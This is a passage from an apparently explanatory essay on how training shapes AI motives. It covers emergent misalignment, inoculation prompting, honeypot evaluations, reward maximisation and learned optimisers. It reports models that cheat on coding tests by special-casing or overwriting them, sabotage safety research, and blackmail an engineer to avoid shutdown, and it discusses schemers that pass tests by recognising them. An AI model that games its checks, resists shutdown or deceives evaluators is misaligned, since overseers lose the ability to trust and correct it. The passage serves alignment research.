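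Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated this in 2025 with models trained on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a KL penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards broad misalignment. The broad solution also fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights harmed its fit less. In the two-feature model of the previous section, gradient descent from zero likewise ended at the smallest weights that fit.

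In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of the 29 schedules produced a model that fitted the narrow examples at least as well and was better aligned in general, though the search covered only one model and one subject. They also found that they could use a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer each question afterwards. The starting model therefore strongly influences how the effects of narrow training spread, as it influenced reward models' preferences for love or freedom.

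The effect also depends on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Fast realignment on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the broad solution is easy to remove.

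### Changing the prompt but not the response

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns from unwanted behaviour without removing that behaviour from the training data. Developers add an instruction to produce the behaviour, train the model as usual, and remove the instruction afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

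Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. Suppose the model chooses between Spanish and English with a single logit. Each Spanish example pushes that logit in proportion to 1 minus the probability of Spanish. If the instruction raises that probability from 1% to 99%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

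The content of the instruction matters. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. A prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

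In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of four instructions that asked for such programs, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every example was a hack. In other settings, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording could still make an instruction much less effective, as happened when "Behave as if" was changed to "Respond as if" in a task about agreeing with users' mistakes.

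Some of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes merely from using a different prompt after training. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may learn to show the trained behaviour mainly when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed the trained traits. Using thousands of rephrased inoculation prompts often restored the wanted trait, but in most settings it also restored some of the unwanted one. Their models were fairly weak, and each result came from a single run.

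This can't be the whole explanation, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that instructions describing the trait did better than placebo prompts. In that paper, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. But suppressing a bad answer doesn't always produce a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer.

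### The same cheat with different consequences

Reinforcement learning gives a closer test of tied motives, because the reward can be the same whether or not the prompt says cheating is acceptable. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misalignment.

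In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model received hints about ways to cheat, and in the runs where it learned to do so, it cheated almost every time. Without an inoculation prompt, its misalignment score rose along with the cheating, but with one, the score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. A model that cheats because the instructions allow it earns the same reward as one that cheats whatever people want, and the prompt affected which of the two resulted. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also tried to reproduce the finding, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested.

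Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same result before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in training environments. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Other documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and models trained on them gave more answers reflecting that preference after learning to cheat, as intended. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, but they tested only one model and one environment.

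Preventing cheating itself is harder than preventing its wider effects. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to overwrite the function that tested its programs, and did so 79% of the time after training. Inoculation lowered the rate in some runs, but in others the model learned to cheat almost every time. The best-protected version also lost the most coding ability. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that inoculated models cheated 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the test prompt, compared with about 50% for an unprotected model under its training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, two Qwen models cheated nearly every time during training but almost never after the added sentence was removed.

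Vague instructions also seem to work better in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers under the instruction, so the instruction was already enough to make the cheating likely. In supervised training, the answers often come from another source and may still be unlikely under a vague instruction, in which case training still pushes the model toward a general change. Mallen points out that a specific instruction requires developers to know in advance how the model will misbehave.

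### Training on reasons

An inoculation prompt gives a bad action a harmless explanation. Developers can also train a model on good actions together with good explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured misbehaviour with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

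| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining, with more reasoning about values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the first two training sets, the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave, so both sets taught the same choice. To get examples with more reasoning about values, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. A bare refusal could come from many motives, including a habit of avoiding one familiar kind of trap, but fewer of those motives fit an answer that explains why blackmail is wrong.

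The advice examples were less like the honeypots, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. They still reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest honeypot set did, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave better results on a broader assessment. The quality of the responses mattered, as the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. This makes it hard to separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers.

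In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts was written to resemble the test. In experiments with a smaller class of model, the advantage of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

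Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The intended motive then earns less reward than the others, and training on good explanations has to counteract that difference. The "reasons" in these examples were also explanations written for users, with the model's private reasoning switched off, so a model might learn to write them without basing its actions on them. The improvement on the honeypots is evidence that this didn't happen in the situations tested.

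### What behavioural tests can reveal

A test can separate two motives only if they lead to different actions in it. An open offer of reward for a harmful act distinguishes an agent that seeks reward from one that has the intended motive, but both the intended agent and a schemer that recognises the experiment will decline. Suppose that, before the test, the chances are 50% for the intended motive, 30% for seeking reward and 20% for scheming. If a tenth of reward-seekers and all of the other agents decline, then a refusal raises the chance of the intended motive to about 68% and the chance of scheming to about 27%. Repeating the test does not change the 5 to 2 ratio between the intended motive and scheming.

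Even without scheming, a model can behave well on standard tests and badly in situations that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples mixed with good ones, or on bad examples followed by good ones. They also tried prompts that asked for insecure code to use in teaching. They then asked the models the same kinds of question with and without a cue from the training data.

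| Model and training | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one recipe in five a poisonous fish dish | 0% | 8.7% when a user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer must be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |
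| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have thought most of these models were safe. As the last row shows, further training made the cued behaviour rare too, but did not remove it.

Inoculation can create such cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, inoculating some models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked their name, uninoculated models said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training instruction again. Some said they were Hitler even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the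 result depends heavily on the wording.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the model gave bad answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when given the original training instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead uses an invented word as the instruction, and describes related work that includes a password developers can block after release.

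Training directly on a test makes that test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on artificial honeypots, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Asking a model about its views can also be misleading. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents, and its answers described cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but later training still made it more misaligned. Observing how a model changes under further training can therefore reveal a difference that does not appear in its answers.

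Developers can also inspect the network's internal computations. Mallen notes that a model has less control over how these appear than over its answers, so a schemer would find them harder to disguise. Current methods for reading them may still be too unreliable to guide training, since training could produce weights that satisfy the method without removing the motive.

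## When training stops short of the maximum

Alex Turner argues that treating inductive bias as a tie-breaker leads to wrong predictions about trained agents. This view assumes that training finds the policies with the highest reward, and that other influences matter only in choosing among them. The main evidence is a mouse that was trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5 by 5 region in the corner of the maze.

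### The mouse with two partial goals

Going to the corner square earns the maximum reward when the cheese is always there, but not when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region. If the region has no walls, a mouse that takes a shortest route from one corner to the opposite one crosses nine of the 25 squares, so it finds randomly placed cheese only 36% of the time. Turner argues that under strict priority, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The actual mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner.

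Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied this mouse, one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained with corner regions of different sizes. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the run, and training lasted 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They analysed 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the routes to the cheese and the corner.

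The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these runs. Three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The distances were the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Straight-line distance doesn't affect reward, because the walls determine how far the mouse must walk, yet it helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

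The researchers also found that they could change the two tendencies separately by intervening inside the network. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese, and changing a single activation out of 32,768 could draw the mouse to a different part of the maze. One adjustment made the mouse seek the cheese less, another made it seek the corner more, and applying both had both effects.

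However, none of this happened under training conditions. In the discussion below *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier forum post by the same team, a team member reported that the mouse performed perfectly when the cheese was in the 5 by 5 region. Reaching the cheese every time doesn't prove that the mouse took the shortest route, but its training reward must have been fairly close to the maximum. A policy of heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese once it is near would earn about as much in training as a policy of going to the cheese from anywhere. The trained mouse could well be a case of selection between policies that tie or nearly tie. But the results refute the simpler assumption that each tied policy pursues a single goal and a researcher only has to list the candidates.

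Turner's alternative is shard theory, in which training builds several drives that activate in different situations, most strongly in those that resemble past rewards. Before the project began, Turner used it to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter. A list of tied policies could not have produced that prediction, because it allows almost any behaviour outside the training region.

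Better evidence against strict priority comes from mazes where the corner policy clearly earned less than the cheese policy. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training kept producing mice that ran to the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, even though the corner policy is suboptimal if any mazes do. Elliott and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory and maze experiment that learning does not necessarily produce optimal agents.

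One reader of the forum post asked whether anyone believes in strict priority. A network that memorised every training example could earn slightly more reward than a more general one, so strict priority would nearly always favour memorisation, which hardly anyone predicts. The reader thought it clear that inductive bias does more than break ties. If so, Turner's objection defeats a view that few people hold, and everyone else still has to explain how much less reward a simpler or more familiar policy can earn and be selected anyway.

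### What an update responds to

Turner gave a more general argument in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, as with the robot that reaches for rubbish. The update does not automatically give the robot a desire for reward, or any information about higher-reward actions it has never tried.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms are guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. If a distant state has an enormous reward, that value eventually spreads to the starting point, and the policy heads for the distant state. Turner compares this to an algorithm that would force a person to cross the world for a very rewarding drug. People can avoid this by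 never trying the drug. An agent in the real world also can't try every action, because some would destroy it, so Turner concludes that the guarantees don't apply to such agents.

A common reply is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim for reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly aim for it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in sight. This second answer relies on ties between aims that earn the same reward.

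The essay therefore makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. An agent might earn the maximum in every training situation without valuing reward, as a mouse that simply loves cheese would. It might also value reward but fall short through lack of skill or luck. Only the part about limited exploration challenges using the optimal set to predict behaviour in training. Turner later added that the essay covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment.

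### Widening the set

The near-optimal set Π_ε allows for training that ends slightly below the maximum reward. A theorem about when misgeneralising policies can survive already relies on this set. Its drawback for predicting what training will produce is that it can grow very quickly with ε.

Suppose training consists of 100 tasks, a policy does each one either right or wrong, and its return is the share it gets right. Counting only what policies do on these tasks, the numbers are:

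| Margin ε | Policies in the near-optimal set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 101 |
| 0.02 | 5,051 |
| 0.05 | About 79 million |
| 0.10 | About 19 trillion |

With a margin of 0.05, the reward still rules out nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, but something else has to determine which of the remaining 79 million training produces. These policies differ even on the training tasks, and some may fail the five tasks that matter most to the designers.

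The set also has a sharp cutoff. With ε at 0.05, a policy that gets 95 tasks right counts as much as a perfect one, while a policy that gets 94 right is excluded. Training has no such cutoff. Updates respond to differences in reward both inside and outside the set, and a strong inductive bias towards a policy just outside it could outweigh that policy's slightly lower reward.

### Weighing reward against prior probability

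A smoother approach gives every policy a weight:

weight(π) = prior(π) × e^(V(π)/τ)

The prior is the probability of getting π if reward had no influence, so it covers the starting model and inductive bias. V(π) is the expected training return as before, and τ determines how much differences in return affect the weights. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that training ends with that policy. The formula has the same form as the one for a KL penalty, but here it applies to whole policies and describes the distribution of outcomes over many training runs.

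Suppose one policy scores 1.00 and another scores 0.99, but the prior favours the lower-scoring one by 1,000 to 1. The odds then depend on τ:

| τ | More likely policy | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The one scoring 0.99 | 905 to 1 |
| 0.01 | The one scoring 0.99 | 368 to 1 |
| 0.002 | The one scoring 0.99 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 0.001 | The one scoring 1.00 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.0005 | The one scoring 1.00 | About 485,000 to 1 |

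The two policies are equally likely when 0.01/τ equals the logarithm of 1,000, at a τ of about 0.0014. Above that value, the policy with less reward is more likely. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the optimal set, and tied policies keep the ratio the prior gave them. Strict tie-breaking is therefore a limiting case of this rule. It is a good approximation when differences in return are large compared with τ, but a poor one for near-ties.

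In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen recommends predicting motives by rough analogy with Bayesian inference. How well a motive does in training updates a prior, and a prediction should be a sample from the posterior distribution rather than whichever motive gained most from the update. Mallen does not expect even dangerously capable AIs to behave in a maximally fit way, because training won't have optimised their behaviour arbitrarily hard. The intended motive could therefore keep a good deal of influence despite earning less reward than the motives that can reach the maximum.

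For the coding agent with five faulty tests in every 100, full honesty earns 0.95 and cheating on the faulty tests earns 1. With τ at 0.05, honesty is the more likely outcome if the prior favours it by more than 2.7 to 1. With τ at 0.01, the prior would have to favour it by more than about 148 to 1.

Sampling from the distribution can give a very different prediction from looking for its peak. In the 100-task example, with the same prior for every policy and τ at 0.01, the perfect policy has the highest weight, 2.7 times that of any policy with a single mistake. But there are so many more imperfect policies that a sampled policy gets about 27 tasks wrong on average. With τ at 0.002, the average is 0.7 mistakes.

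Elliott and colleagues derive a rule of this kind for their idealised learner. After n runs, the probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its prior multiplied by e raised to −n times its average regret. Here n takes the place of 1/τ, so reward counts for more as the number of runs grows. If the other policy's only advantage were fixed prior odds of 1,000 to 1, the policy scoring 1.00 would overtake it after about 700 runs. The learner also favours simpler policies, which can delay the switch much longer.

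Someone can choose the prior and τ afterwards to fit any single result. Several experiments together can test the rule, because it implies that the logarithm of the odds changes linearly with the difference in return. Suppose 90% of runs produce the worse policy when the difference is 0.01, and 50% do when it is 0.02. These results fix τ at about 0.0046 and the prior odds at 81 to 1, so the rule predicts 10% when the difference is 0.03. A very different figure would count against the rule.

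Even if the rule passed such a test on familiar policies, it would still have a weakness when a policy's high return comes from behavior that never occurs in training. The formula counts that return in full, but an actual update can depend only on what happened during training.

### Exploits that never appear

Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sampled answer. The chance that it never appears in 100,000 samples is

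(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

so nine training runs in ten would never encounter it, however much reward it would have earned. After a million samples the chance is still 37%, and it takes about three million to bring it down to 5%.

Those figures assume that the exploit's probability stays constant. As training concentrates on answers that already work, unusual ones may become rarer. If the probability halves every 100,000 samples, the expected number of appearances in an endless run is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the exploit never appears. More training would then do little to help find it.

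Mallen thinks that, for this reason, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain reward hacks, and so behave more like the pretrained model. Forecasts based on the optimal set are then too pessimistic. If an exploit outscores every honest policy, the optimal set contains no honest policy, but training may still produce an honest agent.

Stopping short of the maximum is not a reliable safeguard against well-known kinds of cheating. GPT-5 special-cased or altered the tests in up to 92% of attempts in one *ImpossibleBench* condition, so that kind of exploit would appear almost immediately in training. An exploit can also be easier to find than its overall probability suggests. If it takes two steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the full sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. But the first step alone will appear about 100 times in 100,000 samples.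 If that step earns some reward by itself, training can make it common, and the second step is then much easier to find.

Jhaveri and colleagues give a simple, extreme example of limited exploration. The agent chooses any number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for choosing exactly ½ and 0 for anything else. The best policy always chooses ½. If the reference policy chooses evenly over the whole range, it has zero probability of choosing exactly ½, and so does every policy with a finite KL penalty. The best penalised return therefore stays at 0 as the weight τ approaches zero, while the true maximum is 1.

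Jhaveri and colleagues call a policy reference-optimal if it does at least as well as the reference policy's range of actions allows. They argue that we can't expect more than this from even the best current methods for continuous control when the optimal actions have zero probability. When there are finitely many actions and the reference policy sometimes takes each of them, reference-optimal policies are optimal in the ordinary sense.

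Widening the target slightly shows how an exact calculation differs from sampling. Suppose any number within a band one millionth wide earns the reward. The best policy chooses from the band about 2% of the time under a penalty of weight 0.1, and 99.8% of the time under a weight of 0.05. But a training run that takes 100,000 samples from the reference policy still has a 90% chance of never drawing a number from the band.

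### Can training reach new solutions?

How far exploration limits current language models is in dispute. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker decides whether an answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. Researchers compare the model before and after training by pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

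pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A higher pass@1 after training may only mean that the model gives familiar solutions more consistently. If the starting model's pass@k matches the trained model's when k is large, the starting model could already produce the solutions, though rarely.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that starting models overtook the trained ones. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks were solved by the trained model alone, with up to 1,024 attempts each. That paper reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the gain in pass@1 into parts. Reinforcement learning made models more reliable and better at finishing their answers, but seldom extended the range of problems they could solve. The paper also cites work in which even spurious rewards reproduced much of the usual gain, which suggests that the starting model matters a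 lot.

Overtaking can happen even when every update raises the average score. Suppose a model uses method X half the time and method Y half the time, and X solves three of four problems while Y solves only the fourth. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@8 is 0.996. If training raises the share of X to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.7, but pass@8 falls to about 0.89 because the model seldom tries the only method that solves the fourth problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that if training only reweights strategies shared across problems, and those strategies have become sufficiently specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

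*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes a different mechanism, in which the model loses solutions because training doesn't sample them in time. If a model solves a hard problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so the solution isn't reinforced. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same weights and can make the solution even rarer. In Zhou's experiments, models trained with ordinary GRPO could no longer solve some problems of this sort that the starting model could. Zhou's remedy is to train as usual on problems where the starting model has produced enough correct answers, and to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. Over three random seeds, this improved both pass@1 and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

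Some of the reported overtaking may come from how researchers measured it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that starting models tend to write longer answers than trained models, so a length limit cuts off more of their answers. This can make the two curves appear to cross or hide a real crossing. The paper's problem-by-problem counts did not establish a crossing for any of the pairs of models it examined. This weakens the claim that training makes models worse at large k, but it doesn't show that training teaches them new solutions.

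The clearest counterexample comes from a task where the starting model was less capable. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs, with a checker that tests them. On 300 problems, with up to 256 attempts each, the results were:

| Solved within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
| Only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
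| Only before reinforcement learning | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

The starting model's success rate was 85.7% with 256 attempts, lower than the trained model's 88.2% with eight. When both models had the same number of attempts, the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. With more attempts, the starting model might have solved some of the 33 problems.

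None of these experiments can detect one-in-a-million solutions. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a solution that common would appear often enough in a long training run to be reinforced. The 33 problems show that training can make rare solutions reliable, but not how rare those solutions were. Similarly, training can readily reinforce an exploit that the starting model uses once in a few hundred attempts, but whether it can reinforce much rarer exploits remains unknown.

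### Harm on the way to the maximum

Stopping training early sometimes avoids the harm that maximizing a flawed reward would do, but the intended reward can start to fall well before the flawed one reaches its maximum.

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer. Poor answers get a training reward of 0 and are worth 0 to the designers. Good answers get a reward of 0.9 and are worth 1. An exploit gets a reward of 1 and is worth 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The table shows how the best policy under a KL penalty changes as the penalty's weight, τ, falls.

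| τ | Good answers | Exploits | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 9% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 81% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% | 0.99 | 0.06 |

At first, training reward and intended reward both rise, because training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Once the poor answers are nearly gone, training reward can rise further only if exploits replace good answers. Over the last 0.09 of the rise in training reward, intended reward falls by 0.75, and much of that fall happens before training reward reaches its maximum.

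Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this pattern appears. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers generated several kinds of small environment, including grids, trees and randomly connected states. In each environment, they created training rewards by mixing a random intended reward with another random reward in varying proportions, then optimised each training reward with steadily increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the intended reward ended below the highest level it had reached during optimisation.

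That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and it includes every drop, however small. The policies were calculated exactly, so neither sampling error nor a network's inductive bias can explain the drops. Karwowski and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who found the same rise and fall when they trained language models against a learned reward. Larger reward models and more training data made the pattern less pronounced.

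Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces. Optimisation first moves through the inside of the shape in the direction of the training reward. When it meets a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the training reward, which may lower the intended reward.

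A cleaning robot, for example, has an hour of battery. Its training reward is 2 per hour in the attic and 1 per hour in the kitchen, while its owner values an hour in the attic at 1 and an hour in the kitchen at 2. At first the robot can spend more time in both rooms, and following the steepest increase in training reward takes it to 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, which is worth 1.33 to the owner. The hour is then full, so the training reward can rise only if the robot moves time from the kitchen to the attic. Training to the maximum puts the robot in the attic for the full hour, which lowers the value to the owner to 1.

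Designers who can bound the angle between the training reward and the intended one can use this geometry to decide when to stop training. They stop when the next move could lower a possible intended reward within that bound. For the robot, the angle is about 37 degrees. Sliding along the face is safe only if the angle is below about 18 degrees, so the method stops at 40 and 20 minutes. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the method avoids the drop in intended reward if the bound is correct. If the bound is too large, training stops while the intended reward could still have risen.

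Stopping early can also do harm, because training may pass through a bad policy on the way to a good one. Suppose honest programs earn 1, programs that special-case most of the tests earn 0.95, and programs that fail earn 0. The starting model writes an honest program once in 10,000 attempts, special-cases the tests in about 10%, and otherwise fails. The only optimal policy is to always write honest programs. With a penalty weight of 0.1, however, the policy that scores best after the penalty special-cases the tests 99.8% of the time. Honest programs become more common than special-cased ones only when the weight falls below about 0.007. Sampling adds to the problem, since honest programs may disappear before training has reinforced them.

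The corner-seeking stage of Elliott and colleagues' mouse is an example from actual training. Only going directly to the cheese earned the maximum reward, so inspecting the optimal policies would have revealed no problem. But a designer who stopped training at the corner-seeking stage to avoid over-optimising the reward would have kept a mouse that heads for the corner.

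## When the trained policy searches for itself

Training may stop well short of the highest reward. If the policy it produces makes decisions by searching through possible plans, the policy may also fall short of its own objective. Its behaviour then depends on two maximisations, one during training and one whenever it acts.

### Two searches with two objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition is about how a system works, so good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

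A learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that fits this definition. Training searches for a policy π with a high expected return V(π), while the learned optimiser searches for a plan p with a high score M(p), where M is its learned objective. Nobody writes M down, and training favours it only because plans that score high on it also earn reward during training.

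Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors ties in training reward with one that searches for routes to red things. After training, the second agent enters a room with a blue door and two red chairs that are equally near. Its plans for reaching the two chairs tie under M. The training reward would give both plans 0, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice unless training resumes.

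| | Training | Learned optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Searches over | Policies | Plans for the current situation |
| Objective | Expected training reward, V | Learned objective, M |
| Ties between | Policies with equal V | Plans with equal M |
| Typical limit | Some behaviour never occurs, so training can't reinforce it | The search examines few plans or looks only a few steps ahead |

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The mouse that runs to an empty corner, for example, may only be following simple habits without comparing plans.

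### Planning in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network of 1.29 million parameters to play it, without building in a planning program (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). They then fitted a probe, a simple model that predicted box movements from the network's internal activity. Its predictions were over 90% accurate 50 steps ahead.

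A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the network's internal activity so that the probe would predict a different direction, and the box went that way in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without trapping the box in 82.5% of cases.

The plan also improved with time. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without them, the agent often walked in circles early in a level, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The extra steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that the agent circled mainly to gain time for planning.

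A network can have a plan without comparing it with other plans. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They could not find a value for each plan inside the network they studied, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, explains much of the mechanism. The network keeps maps of the grid that mark where a box or the player will move in each direction. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a path that hits a wall fades from the blocked end. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 maps that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps.

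The network also breaks ties itself. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Activity for each direction suppressed activity for the other. The weights that reinforce "down" happened to be stronger than those for "right", so only the down-first route remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

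The network usually chooses a short path because it tends to connect first. Each step reduces the reward, but the activity along a path doesn't encode the path's length. To test this explanation, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path.

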